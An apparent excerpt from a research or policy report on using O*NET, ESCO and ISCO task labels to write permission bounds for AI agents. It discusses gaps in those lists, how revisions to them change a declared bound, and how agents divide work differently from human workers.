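Two coders can agree on the right label for an agent's work only if the list contains one. O\*NET, ESCO and ISCO describe what people do in paid jobs, which only partly overlaps with what a software agent does. A list may contain a digital task without identifying it as digital. It may also lack tasks that people already do, workflows that are too new to be listed, and work that belongs to no occupation. Some of these gaps matter much more to a deployer than others.

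### Which tasks happen on a computer?

O\*NET has no field that records whether people do a task on a computer. Researchers who want only the computer tasks usually ask a language model to pick them out, and their results differ widely.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked workers which digital tasks they would hand over to an agent. It included tasks that a person can complete on a computer and does at least monthly, in occupations that mainly involve computer use. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of which tasks workers find meaningful, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the same two computer-use conditions and ended up with almost five times as many tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude to judge only whether each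 task mainly requires digital or physical work.

| Filter | Tasks | Occupations | Tasks per occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer tasks done at least monthly (Shao) | 2,131 | 287 | 7.4 |
| Mainly digital tasks (Wang) | 5,806 | 743 | 7.8 |
| Computer tasks, with many occupations exempt (Ranjit) | 10,131 | 512 | 19.8 |
| No filter (all of O\*NET) | 18,796 | 923 | 20.4 |

The exemption probably explains most of the difference between the first and third rows. Ranjit and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o had rejected some occupations that AI clearly affects, such as nursing and teaching, so they let 427 of their final 512 occupations skip the filters. Their average of 19.8 tasks per occupation is nearly the same as O\*NET's, so they must have kept almost the whole task list for most of these occupations. A nurse's list includes physical care as well as record-keeping. The count of 10,131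 is therefore closer to a count of all tasks in occupations that use computers.

The monthly condition also removes some tasks from the first row. Ranjit and colleagues mention a limit to daily or weekly tasks in their overview, but their detailed method uses frequency only later, to shorten the list for a survey. A frequency limit makes sense in a survey, because people can describe what they do often, but it would be a mistake in a list of possible permissions. A company files its tax return only once a year and would still want to decide whether an agent may do it.

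Another weakness is that the question put to Claude allowed only two answers. When a manager settles a quarrel between employees, the work is neither digital nor really physical. This may partly explain why 88% of management work came out as digital, compared with 70% of legal work.

A deployer writing one bound can mostly ignore the missing field, because they know that the agent is software and can permit a task without asking how people usually do it. The gap causes more trouble for a company that wants to sell a tool for writing bounds, since it would probably want to offer customers only computer tasks. Depending on how it filters the tasks, its menu might contain 2,000 entries or 10,000, and the shorter menu would omit tasks that O\*NET contains. Nobody can calculate what share of digital work O\*NET covers without first deciding what counts as digital.

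A related problem is that many of O\*NET's broader activity labels fit digital and physical work equally well. "Monitoring Processes, Materials, or Surroundings" could describe a worker who watches a furnace or an agent that watches a server. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET to see how much of human work the benchmarks represent. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of job families (13 of 23) but 85.4% of work activities, which matches 35 of the 41 generalized activities. The figure for activities is higher partly because a single task can involve several activities, and partly because many of the labels are "modality-agnostic" in this way.

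So coverage is high partly because these labels specify little. Suppose an agent reads photographs that engineers send in, and its deployer therefore permits it to inspect equipment. If someone later connects the agent to a drone, the label still fits, although the agent can now do things that nobody considered when they wrote the bound.

ESCO labels some of its entries as digital skills, but the label covers skills that involve digital technology, not all work that software can do. Checking accounting records isn't obviously a technology skill, yet the invoice agent does it entirely on a computer. Filtering ESCO by this label would return entries about programming and using software, which might be enough for a coding agent. For an office agent, the filter could remove most of the skills that the deployer wants to permit. It also can't add skills that are missing from ESCO.

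### Tasks that workers do but O\*NET doesn't list

Some occupations have no task list. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, found 47 such occupations among the "All Other" categories, which hold jobs that fit nowhere else. *Working with AI* (2025), which measures how far generative AI applies to different occupations, left out 74 occupation codes for lack of task data, along with every military occupation. The remaining codes covered 149.8 million of the 151.9 million workers in the US employment data, or almost 99%. This gap will affect few deployers outside the armed forces, which the employment data don't include.

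Missing tasks within the listed occupations are more of a problem. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) presents new task lists built from interviews with workers. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes this work for six occupations. An interview system collected 2,726 task reports from 132 workers, and the researchers combined these into 202 statements. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted them as task statements, but not all of them are necessarily in the public database. Another 318 workers rated the statements for relevance and importance.

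The current release of O\*NET lists 118 tasks for the same six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). Of TaskNet's 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 revised an existing description. The other 65 presumably matched an existing task without revision.

Each list contains tasks that the other lacks. TaskNet matched only 75% of O\*NET's 118 tasks, leaving about 30 that appear only in O\*NET. Some may be out of date, and others may be so rare that none of the 22 or so workers mentioned them. A deployer who copied an occupation's O\*NET list into a bound could therefore permit some work that hardly anyone in the occupation does and omit work that people in the occupation do regularly.

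How serious the 79 missing tasks are depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. If a bookkeeper reports correcting an employee's tax code after the payroll has run, a strict reader would find no matching task in O\*NET, while a generous one would put it under "Prepare and process payroll information". Neither EconoTimes nor Nordqvist explains where the researchers drew the line. TaskNet seems to divide work more finely than O\*NET, since its 123 statements with a counterpart correspond to only about 88 O\*NET tasks. A few of the 79 might likewise be details of broader tasks that O\*NET already has.

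A very generous matching rule can hide missing tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matches summaries of AI chats to O\*NET tasks. It instructs the model to keep any task that involves the same core skill, even in a different field, and to reject only tasks with "NO conceivable connection" to the chat. One of its examples matches calculating an equilibrium constant in chemistry to calculating amounts of chemicals with formulas. Under that rule, TaskNet's researchers would have found few missing tasks. The rule is reasonable for chat summaries, which leave out a lot, but an auditor who applied it to a bound on an agent's tasks would approve almost any task. For permissions, a task counts as covered only if the label clearly includes it.

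TaskNet's researchers also checked both lists against reports from workers who had not helped to build TaskNet. O\*NET covered 79% of the tasks in those reports and TaskNet covered 89%. These are probably the most useful figures for a deployer, since they give more weight to tasks that workers mention often. They suggest that if a deployer gave an agent ten tasks like those in the reports, about two would have no label in the occupation's O\*NET list and about one would have none in TaskNet's.

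The difference was much smaller for employers' job postings, where TaskNet matched 72.5% of the activities mentioned and O\*NET matched 70.2%. Perhaps employers describe jobs in the same general terms as O\*NET, while workers mention details that neither the postings nor O\*NET usually records. A deployer who bases an agent's permitted tasks on a job description might not notice the missing tasks until the agent starts work.

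The gap may be smaller for a deployer who can choose labels from any occupation. EconoTimes' count of 118 covers only the six occupations, and a task missing from one occupation's list may appear in another's. The invoice agent needed tasks from three occupations. The six occupations are also a small sample, and other occupations may have larger or smaller gaps. Some of the 79 tasks may not involve a computer, and a software agent would never need those.

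AI accounts for little of the difference between the lists. EconoTimes cites a post in which Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, says AI adoption created or reshaped five tasks. These include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-written legal material. TaskNet added or revised 137 tasks in total, so most of the changes seem to concern ordinary work that O\*NET had missed or described badly.

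### Workflows that are too new for the list

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for newer kinds of work when they designed the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, which has agents carry out long professional projects on a computer. They wanted to cover as many fields of digital work as possible, so they started from all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET and built their own categories in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini read each occupation's title, description, tasks, activities and examples of software. It kept occupations with expert work that people can produce on a computer and that others can check objectively.
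2. The researchers merged O\*NET's specialisms into the broader occupations they belong to, which left 117.
3. They grouped these by field, method and the kind of product into 51 "subdomains". One occupation could belong to several.
4. They looked for established digital workflows that the official occupations lacked or described too thinly, using research roadmaps such as those of the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation. This led them to add four subdomains and make seven extensions to existing ones.

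The result was 55 subdomains. Hundreds of occupations passed the other filters, but only 117 remained, mainly because Sun and colleagues also required outputs that someone could check objectively. A job made up of conversations and judgement calls might fail this test even if it is done mostly on a computer.

Only four of the 55 subdomains (7%) are new, but there are also seven extensions. If each extension belongs to a different one of the other 51 subdomains, a fifth of all subdomains needed something that the official occupations didn't supply. This fraction doesn't measure how much work the subdomains contain or how many agents do it.

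These categories are too broad for someone writing a bound to borrow, because each one covers a whole field. "Biomolecular Structure & Design", for example, includes simulating how a drug candidate attaches to a protein, adapting a gene to a host organism and drafting the plasmid that will carry it. A laboratory might want an agent to run the simulation and leave the other two tasks to its staff. The broad labels were enough for Sun and colleagues, who used the subdomains to make sure they collected projects from every field.

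*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a separate way to track the automation of AI research, so this work may need finer labels too. Work of this kind employs few people but may be a large part of what agents do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agent benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computer and mathematical occupations, which have only 7.6% of US employment. Stein's data on published tools show a similar concentration. A gap in the description of software and AI work would therefore affect many more bounds than one would expect from the number of human workers.

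### Work that is nobody's job

An agent that returns its owner's shoes or plans a family holiday does work that doesn't belong to any occupation. O\*NET uses surveys of people about their jobs, and ISCO groups jobs, so neither is designed to list what people do for themselves. Some of ESCO's skills aren't tied to a single occupation, but the European Commission wrote them for employment and training.

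The benchmark study by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues offers some evidence of how often digital tasks fall outside O\*NET's lists. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find every O\*NET job family and work activity that applied to each task. It found no job family for 8.0% of the tasks and no activity for 3.7%. Personal errands such as shopping and travel planning may explain part of this, because the study included any benchmark with at least some tasks that resembled real work. A vague task description can also leave a model without an answer.

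Many errands did get a label. One of the benchmarks, WebShop, consists of online shopping tasks, which GPT-5 matched to two of the 23 job families (8.7%). The match makes some sense, because buying shoes for yourself is much like buying office supplies for an employer. The more specific activity labels could often describe an errand well enough.

Occupations don't fit a personal agent, which spends its owner's money on its owner's instructions. A purchasing clerk has an employer, a budget and usually somebody who approves large orders, and a reader who sees that occupation in a bound can guess at some of this. A personal agent's bound could use an O\*NET activity without an occupation, but it would have to add whose accounts the agent may use and when it has to ask. The lists have usable words for many errands, even though they were written for work.

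Agents also do work that exists only because they are agents. According to Sun and colleagues, the software that runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex now typically includes "sub-agent dispatch", which lets an agent start other agents and give them parts of its work. It also includes a component that compresses the record of earlier steps so that a long project fits in the model's limited memory. No occupation in O\*NET involves either task.

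The nearest human equivalent of directing sub-agents is managing people, which O\*NET covers with labels such as "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures". If a deployer used this label to let an agent split a search among three copies of itself, the bound as written would also permit the agent to run a department. The finance scheme by Hsu and colleagues has a specific class of action for creating further agents, which suggests that people who write bounds need a term for it.

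However, that term doesn't have to come from a list of human work. An agent starts a sub-agent to get something else done, such as finding a missing invoice. If a bound uses labels for purposes and tool permissions for means, the agent's purpose is still to check invoices, and the deployer can control sub-agents through the tool that creates them. The tool might allow at most three at a time and give them no access that the first agent lacks. Compressing its own records is also a means to an end. Errands are harder to handle this way, because the list fails to describe their purpose.

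### Does a gap only cause refusals?

A gap in an allow-list can sometimes do harm, even though it leads only to refusals. An agent that reaches an unlisted step halfway through a job may leave records inconsistent, with a payment scheduled but nothing in the ledger. An agent that monitors a company's servers might notice one failing at night and have no permission to restart it. A deployer can reduce this risk by testing the agent on complete jobs and having it alert someone when it has to stop.

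The larger problem is that the deployer may fill the gap with a label that is too broad. Customers notice a refused request on the first day, but nobody may notice an unnecessary permission until something goes wrong. A deployer whose product keeps refusing ordinary work is therefore under pressure to find a label that allows it. If no narrow label fits, the easiest solution is to use a broader category from the level above.

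If the company used the intermediate activity "Execute financial transactions" to cover the missing task of paying suppliers, it would give the invoice agent permission for 140 listed tasks.

Software that suggests labels could make this worse by hiding the gap. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* first uses software to select the three O\*NET tasks closest in meaning to each chat as candidates. Such a search can always return three tasks, even when none is close. If a tool for writing bounds worked the same way, a deployer would see three reasonable-looking suggestions and might never learn that O\*NET had no task for the work. The tool could avoid this by leaving out suggestions below a minimum similarity, but someone would have to choose and test that minimum.

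The drift towards generic labels that Bick and colleagues found in chat logs is only indirect evidence for this, because a deployer knows context that the logs' coders lacked. The deployer might still choose a broad label for commercial reasons, because it prevents refusals. Chat logs can't show how strong that temptation is.

TaskNet's 79 missing tasks would be good for testing this. Researchers could describe agents that do some of these tasks, ask developers to write bounds for the agents in O\*NET terms, and count how often the developers leave a missing task out, choose a neighbouring task or choose a broader activity. They should also record how many extra tasks each choice permits, since a neighbouring task may add very little while an intermediate activity may add a hundred. If most developers left the missing tasks out, the claim that gaps are safe would look much stronger.

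Until somebody does this, requiring every entry in a bound to come from the list seems unwise. A better rule would let the deployer add its own entries, provided the declaration marks each one as an addition and defines it. For example, a software company could add "evaluate AI systems: run the approved tests on models that are not yet in use, and report the scores". It could cite the nearest O\*NET task for orientation without permitting the agent to do that task. An auditor would then know which entries have a public definition and which depend on the company's own wording.

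This brings back some of the free text that a controlled vocabulary is supposed to replace, and two companies would probably describe the same missing task differently. But if TaskNet's figures are typical, only about a fifth of the entries would need free text. The other labels would remain comparable between companies, and the deployer would have less reason to permit 140 tasks to get one.

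## How often are the classifications updated, and what does a revision do to a bound?

O\*NET updates its database every quarter, with the main update in the third quarter. The newest release is 31.0, from August 2026. But a new release can leave nearly all the task statements unchanged, and some occupations have not been surveyed again for well over a decade. A deployer that has written its own entry for a missing task therefore may not find an official one to replace it in the next release.

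### New releases, old entries

O\*NET reports that it updated all 923 of its surveyed occupations in 2025, and an average of 848 a year from 2016 to 2025. These totals count any change to an occupation's data, including new job titles and software found in job postings. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* and its news page for the latest release show that few of these changes concern tasks.

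| Release | Occupations updated | Changes to task lists and ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30.0 (August 2025) | 218 | New ratings for 78 occupations |
| 30.1 (December 2025) | 923 | One occupation's task list revised |
| 30.2 (February 2026) | 886 | None reported |
| 30.3 (May 2026) | Not given | None reported |
| 31.0 (August 2026) | 218 | New ratings for 205 occupations |

In December 2025, every occupation counted as updated because O\*NET had revised its data on work styles and related occupations, but analysts changed only one task list. O\*NET had 18,796 task statements in both May 2025 and May 2026.

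To update its task ratings, O\*NET has to survey workers or experts again, and it takes the occupations in turn. From 2022 to 2025, each main release had new task ratings for 78 to 90 occupations. At that rate, updating all 912 occupations with survey data would take 10 to 12 years. The August 2026 release had new ratings for 205 occupations. At that rate, a full round would take about four and a half years, but one release isn't enough to show that the faster pace will last.

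O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* reports 2,561 survey-based updates to 881 occupations between April 2003 and August 2024, or about three per occupation in 21 years. Of those occupations, 110 had received only one update. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) reports that the oldest data in release 29.1 came from 2006 and that the average sample was 71 observations per occupation, all from a single point in time.

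A recent date on a task statement may only show when workers last rated it, and an analyst may have written the statement many years earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) compared O\*NET releases 22.3 (2018) and 27.0 (2022) and found that about 54% of the occupations they matched had exactly the same tasks in both. O\*NET published 480 survey-based updates in the main releases of that period, enough for roughly half of its occupations, so many of the unchanged lists probably belong to occupations that received no update.

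### How a new task gets in

Most new tasks start with suggestions that workers write on the O\*NET questionnaire. Lewis, Gregory and Morris (2025), in *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O\*NET Database*, explain that once a year analysts look for similar suggestions from several people and combine them into one statement. The statement goes into the Emerging Tasks file and into the next survey of that occupation. If at least 25% of respondents say the task is relevant to their job, O\*NET keeps it.

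O\*NET has made the analysts' part quicker. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised process in which language-processing software handles some of the review steps. However, the longest delay is usually the wait afterwards for the task's occupation to be surveyed again.

The oldest statement still waiting in release 30.2 was "Reline furnaces using ramming material", which O\*NET dates to June 2007. "Conduct employee safety training", for managers of geothermal plants, dates from July 2011. O\*NET had recorded nine write-ins for it by release 25.1, so a lack of support doesn't explain the delay. An AI agent could easily do some of the waiting tasks, such as "Write code for statistical applications", which has been waiting to be added to the list for statistical assistants since July 2015.

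A deployer can't tell from the current file how long ago somebody first noticed that a task was missing, because the date on a statement can change between releases. A statement about gambling managers rearranging the games on their floor was dated July 2014 in release 25.1 and August 2023 in release 30.2, perhaps because workers suggested it again in a later survey.

Lewis and colleagues, at the centre that runs O\*NET, tried a different route for one technology. O\*NET already listed job titles such as "Drone Operator", but it had no task statements about using drones. They added some in four steps:

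1. OpenAI's GPT-4 read the description and task list of each of the 923 occupations and suggested tasks that were missing. This produced 9,366 candidates and cost less than $40.
2. The researchers searched the candidates for drone-related topics and wording, which left 103.
3. Two analysts separately checked whether each candidate was new, practical, specific enough and likely to belong to that occupation. They removed 41 and edited the rest where necessary.
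4. Twelve drone experts, working in four groups, rated the remaining 62. The researchers dropped four, postponed three and published 55.

GPT-4's suggestions took almost no effort to produce, so most of the effort must have gone into checking them. GPT-4 worked from the August 2023 task lists, but the new statements weren't released until May 2025. Even then, they went into the Emerging Tasks file, where they have to wait for the usual surveys.

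Those surveys will be a useful check, because the experts came from a drone training programme for colleges. They know what drones can do but may know less about the daily work of a private detective or a roofer. They rated 56 of the 62 tasks as already relevant to the occupation. Workers may rate fewer as relevant, and any new statement that fewer than a quarter of workers recognise will be removed.

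Job advertisements could provide fresher evidence. Meisenbacher and colleagues built software that finds O\*NET tasks in job ads, and used it on 155 million ads to produce monthly figures from 2015 to 2025. These figures could show that a task is becoming more common years before the next survey does. But the software only matches ads to existing O\*NET tasks, so somebody would still have to write the new ones. It also makes some odd matches. It matched a barista ad to serving hot drinks, but also to "Determine packaging requirements".

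### ESCO, ISCO and the US occupation codes

The European Commission releases ESCO much less often. In a major update, it can add, change or remove occupations and skills, while a minor update mostly corrects and clarifies existing entries.

| ESCO version | Date | Occupations | Skills and knowledge concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | July 2017 | 2,942 | 13,485 |
| 1.1 | January 2022 | 3,008 | 13,890 |
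| 1.2 | May 2024 | 3,039 | 13,939 |

ESCO version 1.2.1, from December 2025, is a minor update. Between 2017 and 2024, ESCO's lists of occupations and skills each grew by little more than 3%, but these are net figures, so the Commission may have replaced more entries than that. A declaration should still name the ESCO version, because ESCO's permanent identifiers protect a bound from renumbering but not from a change to the description behind an identifier.

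ISCO changes even more slowly. The current version dates from 2008 and replaced one from 1988. The ILO scheduled the first full draft of the next version for 2025 to 2027 and plans to present the result to the International Conference of Labour Statisticians in 2028. Some codes will change, which will also affect the ESCO occupations beneath them.

The last revision shows why a bound that cites an ISCO code needs to give the version's year. Code 4211 meant cashiers and ticket clerks in the 1988 version but means bank tellers in the 2008 version. A program that looked up an old code in the new list would find a valid entry, so it would report no error and let a ticket-selling agent do a bank teller's work.

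The United States plans to revise the SOC, which underlies O\*NET's occupation codes, in 2028 too. O\*NET takes time to adopt a new version. It didn't move to the 2018 SOC until release 25.1, which came out after August 2020. A similar delay would bring the 2028 codes into O\*NET in about 2030 or 2031.

### What happens to a declared bound

Some revisions change only how a classification identifies a label, while others change what work the label describes. O\*NET's recent releases include both kinds.

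O\*NET retires a task from an occupation's list when too few respondents find it relevant. Until 2024 the minimum was 10% of respondents, and release 29.0 raised it to 25%. The change affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, not counting the 80 occupations with new ratings in that release. The database had 19,281 statements in release 28.3, according to O\*NET, and 485 fewer by release 29.3.

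This could happen without any change in those 228 occupations. If a company had permitted its agent to do one of the 466 tasks, a program that checked the bound against the new release could fail to find the task and block the work. The rule makes sense for a career website, since a student doesn't need to read about a task that one worker in six does. But an agent may do only one specialised task, which could easily be one that few people in the occupation do.

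Release 30.3 gave O\*NET's work activities new identifiers. A bound that cited "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data" by its old identifier would have stopped matching the database in May 2026, even if the activity was the same. O\*NET published a table for converting old identifiers to new ones, so a deployer that noticed the change could repair the bound quite easily.

In release 28.3, O\*NET revised task statements in 39 occupations to update the language about people with disabilities. That kind of edit should rarely affect what an agent may do. Some of the revisions proposed in the Emerging Tasks file would matter much more. One would change the end of task 20734, which is about mechanical engineers investigating equipment failures, from "recommend remedial actions" to "recommend or perform remedial actions".

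This is a small correction to a description of engineers, but a bound on an agent may exist mainly to separate recommending a repair from carrying it out. Similarly, astronomers' task 20049 would change from reviewing scientific papers to writing and reviewing them. Revisions can also narrow a task. Interior designers' task 1739 begins with subcontracting work, while the proposed version begins with reviewing contractors' bids.

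O\*NET has not yet adopted these revisions. If it does and keeps the same task IDs, a bound that cites task 20734 will permit repairs even though no one at the company decided to allow them. If it issues new IDs, the same bound will cite a number that no longer exists, and the agent may lose permission even to recommend a repair, which is more annoying but safer.

A revision can split one task into two. O\*NET proposes to replace potters' task 21211, which begins "Mix and apply glazes to pottery pieces", with one task for mixing glazes and another for applying them. Both proposals cite 21211 as the original. A deployer that had permitted the old task would have to permit both new ones to keep the same bound. It could also permit only one of them, which it couldn't do before the split.

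When O\*NET moved to the 2018 SOC, it changed the code, title or description of 345 occupations, about a third of the total. For 53 occupations, it assembled temporary data from one or more of the older occupations they replaced. If a bound permits a whole occupation and O\*NET merges that occupation with another, an automatic conversion will add the other occupation's work to the bound.

A new link between a task and a detailed activity can widen a bound that permits the activity, even if the bound's wording and identifiers stay the same. Release 31.0 has 237 more of these links than the release before it, an average of one new link for every nine activities. That average is small, but a single new link to a task like "Approve and pay bills" is enough to cause trouble.

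### Pinning a release or following the latest

A deployer can pin the bound to one release, so that "O\*NET 31.0, task 20734" always means what it meant in August 2026. It can instead follow the latest release and let the bound change whenever O\*NET does.

Following the latest version is the easier option, and a developer may choose it without realising. O\*NET's web service always returns the latest database, and the permanent web addresses of its entries lead to the latest version of each. This suits career websites. It also keeps all the companies following O\*NET on the same list at any given time, which makes their declarations easier to compare.

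Following new releases gives a third party control over the agent's permissions. O\*NET's analysts edit task statements to describe workers accurately, and they have no reason to consider whether an edit will give someone's agent access to a bank account. Following also makes past actions harder to judge. If an auditor investigates a June payment by looking up the bound in September, the label may have changed meaning since the agent paid. The log would have to record which release was in force for each action.

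Pinning a bound to one release lets the auditor read the same words that the deployer read. O\*NET keeps an archive of past releases, and a deployer can attach the relevant text to the declaration, so nobody has to depend on O\*NET's website staying the same. However, a pinned bound gradually becomes outdated because it misses new tasks and corrections. Two vendors that pinned different releases may also appear to permit different work when only the numbering differs.

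That comparison gets harder the longer a deployer puts it off, and is much easier for a company that converts its bound every year. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares tasks from the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which O\*NET replaced, with those in O\*NET's 2018 data. The researchers couldn't match tasks directly by identifier or exact wording, so they had to build a network that allowed for different phrasing and for tasks that had split or merged. Economists can accept some wrong matches in such a network, but in an allow-list each wrong match could give an agent a permission it shouldn't have.

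Pinning with a regular review therefore seems the better choice. The deployer can have a program list what a new release would add to the bound. If ↓B(r) is the set of everything that bound B permits under release r, the additions in the August 2026 release are

↓B(31.0) ∖ ↓B(30.3)

which means everything permitted under 31.0 that was not permitted under 30.3. Swapping the two sides gives the losses. The program should treat a task as the same only if both its ID and its wording match, since otherwise it would miss a change like "recommend or perform". It also has to convert any identifiers that O\*NET has changed, or else the whole bound will appear to be new.

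A person should approve every addition before it takes effect. Removals are less urgent because the pinned bound still permits the old work, but the deployer should find out why a task disappeared. If O\*NET dropped it only because too few workers do it, the deployer could reasonably keep the old label and mark it as from an earlier release. One review a year, after the main release, would probably be enough, since a pinned bound doesn't change between reviews.

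### Does new capability need new labels?

Agents are improving much faster than any of these schedules. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Over the year between two main O\*NET releases, that rate gives

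2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

so agents could handle tasks about ten times as long by the time the next main release came out.

Longer tasks don't necessarily need new labels, even in a list whose entries can go fifteen years without an update. O\*NET's task statements don't specify how long a task takes. "Reconcile records of bank transactions" covers both ten minutes' work on one account and a week's work on a thousand, so it still describes what an agent does when the agent progresses from the first to the second.

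Even the drone statements mostly describe new ways to do existing work. For example, "Use drones for inspecting roofs, gutters, and other hard-to-reach areas of buildings" describes a new means to an old purpose, so a deployer that uses labels for purposes and tool permissions for means could manage without it. A few statements do describe a new purpose, such as managing drone traffic around an airport. Agents will presumably create some new purposes too, and the deployer will need its own entries for these until O\*NET adds them.

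A study by Chen and colleagues offers some indirect support. They searched 14 million job postings from Chinese companies for skills that didn't match an occupation's O\*NET tasks in 2018 but did in 2022. Companies with more AI patents asked for more of these skills before the update. The skill names came from ESCO, so in many cases a usable label may already have existed, and O\*NET may only have been late in connecting it to the occupation. That delay would be a bigger problem for a bound that permits a whole occupation than for one that picks labels individually.

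New capability has a more worrying effect on labels already in the bound. A deployer may have permitted a broad activity in early 2025 knowing that the agent could manage only the simplest tasks under it, so the agent's limited ability also restricted what it did. If the company later switches to a stronger model, the agent may be able to do everything the label covers, including tasks that nobody had thought worth excluding. Pinning can't prevent this, because no label has changed. The company would have to review the bound whenever it replaces the model or adds a tool, and check what the agent could now do under each label.

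## Do agents divide work where the classifications divide it?

Even a task label that stays the same for years can fit an agent badly, because it covers a piece of work suited to a person. O\*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job and how often they do it, but not who starts it and who finishes it. The task statements therefore rest on an unstated assumption that one trained person does each task from start to finish.

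The person doing a task supplies whatever the task statement leaves out. A clerk resolving a customer's complaint remembers the customer's letter while looking up the order, notices that the dates don't match, and knows when to fetch a manager. *Working with AI* acknowledges that a list of activities misses this "connecting glue between tasks", which also contributes to the value of work.

Agents may not divide work where the classifications do. An agent may reach the same result by different steps, several agents may share one task, or a single program may do several tasks at once.

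### Sixteen tasks, done by people and by agents

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on the same 16 tasks, which covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three qualified freelancers were hired for each task, 48 in all, and could use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

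A recording tool captured the freelancers' clicks and keystrokes, with screenshots. Even after the researchers merged consecutive key presses and scrolls, a person took 981 actions on average and an agent 34, so nobody could compare the recordings action by action. The researchers turned them into comparable workflows in three steps:

1. Software cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for example from a browser to a code editor.
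2. A language model merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose. It gave each piece a goal and arranged the goals in a hierarchy, from the whole task down to single clicks.
3. A model matched the steps of one workflow to those of another, and the researchers refined the matches by hand.

| Workflows compared | Steps that match |
| --- | --- |
| Agents with people | 83.0% |
| People working without AI, with one another | 84.0% |
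| People who used AI for part of the task, with people working without it | 76.8% |
| People who used AI for the whole task, with people working without it | 40.3% |

At the top of the hierarchy, agents resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. They also kept 99.8% of the matching steps in the same order. A task label such as "clean the data" or "make the slides" would therefore fit both agents and people.

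Most of the resemblance disappears one level down, in the finer steps. Agents matched 34.9% of these steps for people who used programming tools, but only 7.1% for people who didn't. The agents' rate of program use was 93.8%, and they wrote programs even for design. In one task, people processed the data in Excel or a Jupyter notebook and made slides in PowerPoint, while the agents mainly used Python and shell commands. For a company's landing page, one agent drew an image with a Python library and another wrote HTML.

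Some of the hands-on steps that code replaced had also served as checks. Wang and colleagues point out that people who build something on screen can check it as they build it, whereas people who produce it with a program more often have to open the result and inspect it afterwards. A task statement written for a person can omit the checking, so a deployer who uses the statement for an agent may have to add it.

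The last row of the table covers people who gave a whole task to AI. They spent much of their time reviewing and debugging its output, and they worked 17.7% more slowly than people without AI. The task had become two jobs, and its original label describes the one the AI took over but not the reviewing and debugging.

This study is weaker evidence about where deployers would split a task. The researchers gave the agents each task whole, in one instruction, so the unit of work was already the human one. In one follow-up, the researchers did divide a task. Manus had failed at some data analysis because it failed at the step of finding the files. When a person collected the files first, Manus finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

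Wang and colleagues recommend dividing work by how easily a program can do each step. In 2025 that meant giving an agent a spreadsheet to clean and leaving scanned bills to a person. This division can split a single O\*NET task, and it changes whenever models improve. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that an agent may fully automate writing a sorting algorithm but only assist with preparing a lecture on algorithms, so whether it does "the task" depends on how broadly the task is defined.

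### Do newer models still prefer code?

Later work confirms the preference for code in some models and settings, but not in all. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, calls to other programs or file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on such operations and about 37% on the screen. These profiles come from one run per model, so they describe those runs more than fixed traits of the models.

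AI companies have since encouraged the use of code. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 Astra recommends having the model write short programs, where earlier advice relied mainly on a tool for mouse and keyboard actions. *CUAWright* (2026) cites a finding that recent frontier models increasingly use programmatic actions even in settings designed for clicking. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), models could also read and operate a window's buttons and fields as structured data, and three of the four made most of their desktop calls that way.

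*RecreationWorld* (2026) points the other way. GPT-6 Astra used 49.5% of its tool calls to look at the screen and 23.4% to operate it, the largest combined share among the four models, and it also had the highest score. The two findings are compatible because these are shares of calls, and a single call can be either a look at the screen or a program that does an hour's clerical work.

How an agent carries out a task may have little effect on the result. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same models the same tasks and software operations through either a screen or a text interface. Scores on the two interfaces differed by less than about four points in each of four competitions, and were higher with the screen in two of them. A bound that listed the steps of a human clerk, or those of a 2025 agent, would therefore go out of date when the model or interface changed,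 even if the agent still did the same job equally well.

### One program, several tasks

Code also lets an agent fit more work into one action. An agent that clicks has to look at the result before choosing its next click. A program can use loops and conditions to repeat an operation or choose between two without returning to the model. Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on the 82 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 that need no internet access. Their system allows code and gives the model more control over its work. It needed 53% fewer steps on average than agents that could only send batches of screen actions. GPT-6 Astra went from 102 steps per task to 34.

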